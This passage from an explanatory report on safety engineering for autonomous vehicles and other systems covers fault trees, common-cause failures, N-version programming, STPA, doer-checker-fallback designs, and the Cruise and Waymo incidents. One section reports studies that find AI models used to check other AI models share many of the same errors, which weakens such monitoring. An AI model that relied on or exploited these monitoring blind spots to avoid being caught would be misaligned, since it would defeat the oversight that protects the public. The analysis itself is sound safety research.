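    - the code discards her echo as too weak.

The analyst then looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure at the top of the tree. This tree has four, each with one event from the perception channel and one from the checker. If the analyst adds brake failure to the tree, it is a cut set by itself, because neither the channel nor the checker can compensate for it.

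Engineers can also use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a failure. Suppose the perception channel and the checker each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

If one in ten of the channel's failures has a cause that also defeats the checker, the probability of a shared failure is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation.

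A *common-cause failure* occurs when a channel and its checker fail for the same reason. Even a small share of these failures makes the pair much less reliable. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If 1% of the failures share a cause, that rises to about once in 90,000. The share has to fall to 0.1% before common causes contribute no more than independent failures do. Shared causes also limit the benefit of improving the channel and the checker separately. If each becomes ten times more reliable but a tenth of their failures still share a cause, the pair becomes only about ten times more reliable, not a hundred.

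Heavy spray could be a common cause here, since it can blind the camera and weaken the radar echo. A shared power supply could be another, as could a requirement that mentions only people on marked crossings. An engineer can add any of these to the fault tree as a single event that causes both the channel and the checker to fail, but only after thinking of it and estimating its probability.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

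Software developers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. In this method, called *N-version programming*, the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Avižienis helped to propose it in the 1970s. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1984 and published their full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

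The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a program they trusted. Six versions never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the inputs right. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

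Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to specific mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other because they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

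Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Professionals working on a large system might do better, but the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The two researchers had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

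*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of imperfect programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

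The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too big if the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to the specification, which was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and thought that none of their shared faults came from it.

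Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, but 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two programs that had never failed individually, so the third program could not have outvoted them. The result supports generating several programs and comparing them, but not multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often the group will fail.

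### Correlated errors between AI models

Developers now often use one AI model to check another, which works only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the public test results of hundreds of models. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

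Adding more models also helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote did not always choose it.

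Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error on a true-or-false question:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. If both error rates are 0.001 and the correlation is 0.1, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, the same as in the fault tree.

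Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on false claims and concluded that a checker's accuracy matters more than its model family. Taking the checker from a different family, as is often suggested, reduced the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly with another way of reading the models' internal activity.

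That advice suits models that make many mistakes. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, they will often be wrong together by chance, and a correlation of 0.3 only roughly doubles the rate of joint errors. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times, a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 99% of their joint errors. So the designer of a car's safety system has much more to gain from removing shared causes of error.

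Knowing the correlation between every pair of models is not enough to predict how often more than two models will all fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same maths problems to 67 models, and all of them got the same 5.2% of the problems wrong. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure.

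None of these studies compared a camera with a radar. The two sensors work on different physical principles and probably share fewer mistakes than two language models trained on much the same text, but an engineer needs a number to put in a fault tree. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

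### STPA

Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as the result of poor control instead of a chain of broken parts. As *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback going up.

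In the small system, the driving software controls the brakes and gets feedback from the perception channel, the checker and the speed sensor. In a test vehicle, a human operator can override the software, and the company trains and supervises the operator. An FMEA of the camera would leave out the operator and the company, but both belong in the control structure, and both played a part in the Uber crash in Tempe.

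Next, the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it could be unsafe. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*:

| Kind | Example for the "brake" command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command. | A woman steps into the road, and the software does not brake. |
| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe. | The software brakes hard for a reflection, with a lorry close behind. |
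| The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The software detects the woman but waits a second before braking. |
| The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long. | The software releases the brakes when a parked van briefly hides her. |

Uber's one-second delay fits the third row, and the MCAS software on the 737 MAX gave a command when doing so was unsafe. But sorting accidents into the table afterwards is easy and doesn't show that an analyst would have anticipated them.

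Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, when the van briefly hides the woman, the network correctly reports no visible pedestrian, the checker cannot separate her echo from the van's, and the driving software interprets the two reports as a clear road. Every part has followed its specification. The analysts might then add a requirement that the car keep braking until it has positive evidence of a clear road.

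### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to the same collision avoidance system they had analyzed with FMEA. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA, but only 13 were the same. Of the 30 hazards they found in total, they would have missed nine using only FMEA and eight using only STPA. They concluded that the methods give similar results. However, one researcher did the FMEA and another did the STPA, so some of the differences may reflect the people and not the methods.

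Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students, in three groups of seven, identified software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group analysed all three systems, using a different method for each, so every method was tried on every system.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
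|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did better, but the experiment had only three group reports for each method. The researchers classified the requirements partly with a scheme from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA. They also had no complete list of correct requirements to check the students' answers against. The 44% is a share of what the students wrote down, so a method that prompted them to write more would score higher even if the extra requirements were not important.

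Reports from industry are encouraging but less controlled. Teikari reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems and reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that older methods had missed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found a number of defects. Catching those defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot had no comparison group using FMEA, an older method, so the engineers might have found many of the same defects with it.

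The evidence favors using STPA alongside FMEA over replacing FMEA. STPA is better suited to problems that arise between working parts, including the functional insufficiencies that dominate the disengagement reports. FMEA still systematically covers what happens when a camera or a cable breaks.

### Looking for failures in the training process

Many faults in a car's neural network arise during development. Developers may collect too few pictures taken at dusk, label a person with a bicycle as a cyclist, or stop training too early. Several researchers have therefore applied hazard analysis to the development process as well as the finished product.

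*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an attempt to go through training step by step, from the specification and the dataset to the initial weights and the optimisation method. At each step, the team considered what could go wrong and how it would affect the safety of the whole system. They found the effect on system safety intractable to analyse in practice because training is too complex and opaque, so they looked instead at how design choices affect broader properties of the network.

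*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that represents data collection and training as control loops and breaks the neural network down into its layers. The researchers tried it on an automatic emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In the small system, analysts could use DeepSTPA to trace a missed pedestrian back to the people who chose the training pictures, and ask what feedback would have shown them that pictures taken at dusk were missing.

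*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of software that generates images from text, including the preparation of training data. The lead researcher needed 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one part of the process. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to a medical system, from data collection to simulated clinical use. *UniSTPA* (2025) covers end-to-end driving, which earlier STPA studies had largely left out, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced general-purpose AI.

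These studies show that analysts can draw the diagrams and fill in the tables for machine learning, but provide little evidence about whether the resulting systems fail less often. An analyst can reasonably list "too few pictures at dusk" as a cause, but nobody can work out on paper how many pedestrians the network will miss as a result. Developers have to train the network and test it at dusk to find out. A hazard analysis for machine learning therefore mainly produces a list of things to test.

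*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help. That could make the analysis affordable for ordinary software companies. But language models often make the same mistakes as one another, so companies that rely on similar models might overlook the same hazards.

### How complete is the list?

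No method can prove that engineers have found every failure mode. An analyst can calculate every minimal cut set of a fault tree, but only from the events included in the tree. The four kinds of unsafe control action cover most ways a command in the diagram can go wrong, but someone still has to think of the situations in which that command would be unsafe, and commands missing from the diagram are not analysed. Boeing analysed failures of the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors but never examined the wrong reading from a single sensor that contributed to both crashes.

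*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that developers need a systematic method to be highly confident that they have found all the significant risks. Using one may not be enough to justify that confidence.

The overlap between two analyses gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation for the collision avoidance system gives 21 × 22 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards. The two analyses found 30 between them, so about six would remain undiscovered. This assumes that the two analyses missed hazards independently. If some hazards are hard for anyone to think of, just as some parts of the missile program were hard for anyone to write, the real number is higher.

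## What does it mean to fail safely, and how is it tested?

Since a hazard analysis always misses something, engineers also decide in advance what a system will do once it has started to fail. Often it should stop. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train without anyone acting. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes similar logic for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A hazardous operation needs a permit from the protection system, which withdraws the permit when it can no longer guarantee protection.

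Stopping is a good response to failure for trains and particle beams, but much less so for aircraft. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation and a collision could start a fire. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land, so quite a lot of it must still work after the failure. Cars fall in between, because a stopped car may be safe in a car park but in great danger on a motorway.

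### Stop, carry on, or carry on more slowly

Engineers have names for these options but use them inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found many papers on automated vehicles that use "fail-safe" or "fail-operational" without defining them, and ISO 26262 does not define them either. Some authors call a car fail-operational if it continues to operate normally after a fault, while others use the term for a car that keeps going only until it reaches a safe place to stop.

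Stolte and colleagues propose definitions based on whether the system remains safe, whether it still does its job, and how well. Their example is a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, steer the car, and motor A develops a fault.

| Term | What happens after the fault | In the steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The system does its job as well as required. | Motor B can supply all the force the car needs. |
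| Fail-degraded | The system does its job less well, but safely. | Motor B is weaker, but strong enough for careful driving. |
| Fail-safe | The system stops doing its job and enters a defined, safe condition. | Motor A goes limp and leaves motor B free to steer. |
| Fail-unsafe | The system cannot stay safe. | Motor B is too weak to steer the car safely. |

The fail-safe row describes a motor, while the other rows describe the whole steering system. Going limp is a safe way for motor A to fail only if motor B can take over, so examining motor A alone isn't enough to judge whether it fails safely. The labels also depend on which faults occur together. A car may be fail-operational if one motor breaks but fail-unsafe if both do, so calling it "fail-operational" is almost meaningless without listing the faults.

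These definitions assume that the specification is complete and that something has broken. They don't cover functional insufficiencies, such as a neural network failing to recognize a pedestrian, where another part of the car has to detect the problem.

Standards documents also differ on whether a self-driving car that has stopped after a failure is necessarily in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues define a *safe state* as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. When a self-driving car cannot continue, its safety mechanisms are meant to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop at the roadside or in its lane. A draft of ISO 21448 treated the two terms as equivalent, while ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguished them. Stolte and colleagues agree with ISO/TR 4804 because the risk in a minimal risk condition may still be too high.

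### A doer, a checker and a fallback

The small self-driving car used to illustrate hazard analysis had a neural network and a simpler radar checker. The complicated software, or *doer*, does the driving, and the checker controls whether it can continue. Many designs also add a *fallback* that can take over. As with the battery monitor, the strictest standards can then apply to the simple parts, which are the checker, the switch and the fallback, instead of the doer.

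Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses the same idea under the name *run-time assurance*. For a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, it works roughly like this:

1. The doer proposes a command, such as a new heading.
2. The checker compares the drone's position, speed and proposed heading with the boundary.
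3. The checker calculates whether the fallback could still turn the drone round in time if it took over a moment later.
4. If the margin has become too small, the switch disconnects the doer and gives control to the fallback.
5. The fallback carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as turning back or landing.
6. The fallback keeps control until the drone meets a stated condition for going back to normal, or a person resets it.

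The third step matters most. A checker that triggers only when the drone crosses the boundary acts too late, so the trigger has to depend on how much room the fallback needs. The last step prevents control from switching back and forth when the drone is close to the limit.

A fallback also needs enough information to act on. If a car's perception has failed, a fallback that uses the same perception to find a parking space will fail too. Stolte and colleagues describe a design from the German research project UNICAR*agil* that deals with part of this problem. The normal driving software continually plans both the path it intends to drive and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part. If something goes wrong, a separate system called Safe Halt uses the emergency path to stop the car. The car therefore has a stopping plan before the failure happens, but that plan still depends on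 the perception used to make it.

Separation is stricter in the nuclear industry. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for inspecting radioactive areas whose safety system runs alongside its control system and must be physically separate from it, since a shared part could lead to a common-cause failure. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also covers non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

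Deciding what to check is still a problem. It is easy to compare a drone's position with a boundary, but there is no similarly simple way to check whether a system has missed a pedestrian.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, try to get round this by checking whether the network's outputs are consistent over time. Their rule is that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for how measurements may change over time, and software turns it into a monitor. The monitor uses less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network. If the network breaks the rule, the car can make an emergency stop, hand over to a backup controller, or slow down and leave a bigger gap to the car in front.

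### How much time is there?

Detection, switching and the manoeuvre all have to finish before the hazard turns into harm. For a car braking for a pedestrian, the condition is easiest to write as a distance:

v × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / 2a < d

Here v is the car's speed, t₁ the time to detect the failure, t₂ the time to switch to the fallback, and t₃ the time for the brakes to build up pressure. The deceleration is a, and d is the distance to the pedestrian.

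Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. On a dry road it might brake at 7 metres per second squared and need 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 16.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.17 seconds. If switching and building up brake pressure take 0.2 seconds each, the checker has 0.77 seconds to detect that something is wrong.

In one of Yang and Wang's simulated scenes, glare from low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network lost a pedestrian it had been tracking. A car travelling at 50 km/h that didn't brake until the glare passed would hit a pedestrian 30 metres away at about 37 km/h. If a monitor triggered the brakes within half a second, the car would stop nearly four metres short of the pedestrian.

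A monitor also has to avoid braking hard for every brief drop in the network's confidence, which would be dangerous in traffic. In another scene, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and confidence dropped for three frames before recovering. At ten frames a second, the 0.77 seconds available give the monitor seven frames to tell a brief drop from a real loss.

On a wet road, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 24.1 metres, which leaves about 0.02 seconds for detection. That is too short for any monitor that needs several frames. Slowing to 30 km/h raises that time to more than two seconds. For a car driving into low sun or heavy rain, slowing down early may therefore help more than a faster monitor.

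A person can also be the fallback, and the design needs to allow enough time for them to respond. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS depended on pilots responding within about four seconds, but real pilots took longer.

### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the system detects it and responds correctly. Engineers may cut a wire, freeze a bit in memory (as Skoglund and colleagues did with the battery data), or feed the software a camera image with part missing. The method suits safety mechanisms because they rarely operate in normal use. A car could drive for years without needing its fallback, and its developers would learn almost nothing about whether the fallback works.

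Yang and Wang recommend testing with three kinds of disturbance: sensor faults, in which readings drop out, hit their maximum or shift by a constant amount; bad weather; and changes that make the scene unlike the training data. Their own experiment focused on conditions outside the car. They ran a pedestrian detection network, YOLOv4, through 100 ordinary and 100 difficult scenes in a driving simulator, varying rain, fog and sun glare and partly hiding pedestrians behind street furniture.

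In the difficult scenes, the network broke the 30-metre rule in 31 of the 100 runs, each time without warning from the network. The monitor caught 29 of the 31, or 93.5%. Yang and Wang do not report separate detection rates for rain, fog, glare and hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes.

These are good results for a monitor that uses so few resources, but they come from a small number of test scenes. Yang and Wang calculate that the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary scenes, or about one in 28. A car that braked for no reason that often would be unusable. The same statistical method gives a range of about 79% to 99% for the detection rate.

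The two failures that the monitor missed are more worrying than the percentages. In both, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must not label an object a statue if it is a pedestrian. This rule could help engineers test the network in a simulator, where they know what each object is, but a monitor in a moving car could not apply it because the car relies on the network to identify objects.

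The monitor also depends on the network having already seen the pedestrian. It caught the glare failure because someone it was tracking disappeared. If a person stepped out during the glare, there would be no earlier track and so no disappearance to notice. The Uber software in Tempe did detect the woman but kept changing its label for her, and a consistency rule might well have caught that. The experiment tested only detection, so separate tests are needed to show whether the car could have switched to a fallback and stopped in time.

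Testing on real hardware can reveal problems that simulation misses. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the system and built monitors to check them during operation. The monitors detected faults that the engineers injected, but some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation proved to be a problem on the physical test rig.

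### IEEE 7009 and the missing scale

A fault injection test gives a result for one system and one set of faults. In 2017, IEEE began work on a standard meant to allow comparisons between systems. The project request, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), proposed procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving systems that did badly. According to the request, no other standard had a similar scope. With such a scale, a hospital could compare two delivery robots, or a regulator could set a minimum grade.

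IEEE had expected to finish the standard in October 2019, but *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) still describes a draft with issues under discussion. The paper applies the draft to two example uses, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. According to IEEE (2024), its board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, and it was published as IEEE 7009-2024 on 5 July.

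By then the stated scope no longer included the scale. IEEE's catalogue entry omits the sentence about measuring, testing and certifying but keeps the sentences on either side almost word for word, including the aim of providing a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of standards, still includes the old sentence in its entry for the published standard, so people who look up the standard there may expect a grading system.

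The standard may still contain some form of the scale, even though its scope changed. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes the standard as a framework of requirements for designing fail-safe systems. But neither his description nor IEEE's public ones include those requirements or how an assessor would judge a system against them. The only way to find out whether the scale remains is to read the 45-page standard, which IEEE offers free through its GET programme. Until someone finds a scale in the text, it would be unwise to rely on a claim that a product has been graded under IEEE 7009.

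The working group also published links to the literature it had collected. Wallace briefly introduces this literature in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and counts 505 sources: 365 systematic reviews and similar syntheses, 70 empirical studies, 44 standards, 20 summaries and 6 sources on operational systems. The group found them partly by searching a larger collection for words such as "fail", "risk" and "safe".

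The total may make the standard look better supported than it is. The last numbered version before balloting began in November 2023 had 322 sources, and the 505 include material for a later project. Wallace also warns that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the standard. The evidence base shows what the drafters could have read, but it does not explain why a particular requirement is in the standard.

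IEEE approved the later project, P7009.1, in November 2024. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes its subject as interventions when a system in operation behaves anomalously. These interventions would be part of a company's safety management system, meaning its organisation and procedures for controlling risk. The project's literature search includes terms such as "near miss" and "root cause analysis", so the drafters seem interested in learning from incidents as well as responding to them. P7009.1 was still unfinished in June 2026, when Farrell and colleagues listed it among forthcoming standards and described IEEE 7009 as initial guidance.

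The 2017 request also attributes the need for the standard to the danger of systems that keep operating after a malfunction, and calls for clear criteria for when to stop them. Two incidents in San Francisco show why stopping a system can be harder than it sounds.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*.

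After a collision, Cruise's software was designed either to keep the car where it was or to pull it over. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane after a scrape may cause a second crash. In the collision after which a Cruise car dragged a person beneath it, engineering consultants hired by the company found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition when it had not detected the person.

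The fallback itself was dangerous because it relied on the car's assessment of what had just happened, which was wrong. The remote assistance team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately but was still too slow to help, because a car covers 20 feet in a few seconds.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, after California regulators withdrew its driverless permits. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have remained stationary. Cruise updated the collision detection software in its supervised test cars and promised NHTSA it would do the same for the driverless fleet before restarting service. The filing gives little detail on how the new software distinguishes when to pull over from when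 to stay still. The update was never tested in driverless service, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before that service had resumed.

According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how little a company can know about such a rare event. Fault injection could have exposed the flaw much sooner, for example by placing a dummy under a car and checking that the car stays still, but only if testers had thought of a pedestrian being trapped there.

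### The Waymo cars that stayed put

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

According to an account Waymo published within days, its software treats a dark traffic light as a stop sign for every direction, so a car can stop, take its turn and go. Sometimes the car first sends a request to a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited a long time for an answer. The 7,000 figure does not measure how many cars got stuck.

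Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the trouble came from the number of cars relying on it at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 40 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request will take another ten to be answered. Delays like this can develop even if the cars and the quality of the answers stay the same.

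To reveal this, engineers would have to simulate a power cut across the whole fleet and measure how long the cars wait, because a test of one car at one dark junction would not show it. A stopped car also poses more risk when others have stopped nearby, since a fire engine can drive around one car but may not get past a dozen. Stolte and colleagues make the related point that a safe state can depend on how neighbouring systems respond.

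Waymo said it would give its cars information about wider power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency procedures. Fewer requests for human confirmation should mean shorter queues. But Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution, and removing some of them means less human checking at dark junctions. The effect on safety depends on how often the cars misjudge these junctions on their own.

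## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

A tester can find out how often a car misjudges dark junctions by sending it through many of them and counting the mistakes. This works well if mistakes are common, but if they are rare, the tester may finish without seeing one.

Suppose a car crosses 3,000 dark junctions without a mistake. It could still have a fault that shows up once in 10,000 crossings, but a much higher failure rate is unlikely. A car that failed once in 1,000 crossings on average would get through all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05.

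More generally, a system with failure probability p gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. The number of failure-free trials needed is therefore 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to claim.

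"95% confidence" here means that a system failing more often than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a passing system is 95% likely to meet the claimed rate, because that likelihood also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

If the tester sees one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. The tester has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If a tester plans for none, sees one and then extends the test to the one-failure length, the system gets a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time overall instead of 5%.

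### Road deaths and aircraft failures

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

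Even a car that was safer than human drivers could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. One twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how far a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of producing enough data to show it was safer.

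| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to match that rate | Miles to show that a car 20% safer is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore estimate crash and injury rates long before it can estimate death rates, but a car that crashes less often than human drivers could still have more fatal crashes. The human rates are also uncertain, because people do not report every crash, and they change over time. The American death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, so a car that is as safe as human drivers now may be less safe than they are in the future.

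Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But putting that many cars on public roads is already a deployment. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about that distance by June 2026, by the company's count, but they did so in commercial service and their software changed along the way.

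Aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of flight without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

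Showing that equipment meets safety integrity level (SIL) 1 in IEC 61508 would take about 34 years of failure-free running, which 100 units could complete in four months. SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but says such high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

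### Can engineers avoid such long tests?

Two papers in 1993 examined the possible shortcuts and found none sufficient. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli first considered testing many copies at once. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

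Another shortcut is to extrapolate from debugging. Each time engineers fix a bug, the program should fail less often, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If the curve continued, engineers would reach the aviation target after removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

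Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Voting among separately written programs also requires long tests, because the programs can share mistakes. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. To show that joint failures are rare enough, they would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing one extremely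 reliable program.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after a period without failures. Under their assumptions, the chance that the system will run for a further time t, after running for time t₀ without failing, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

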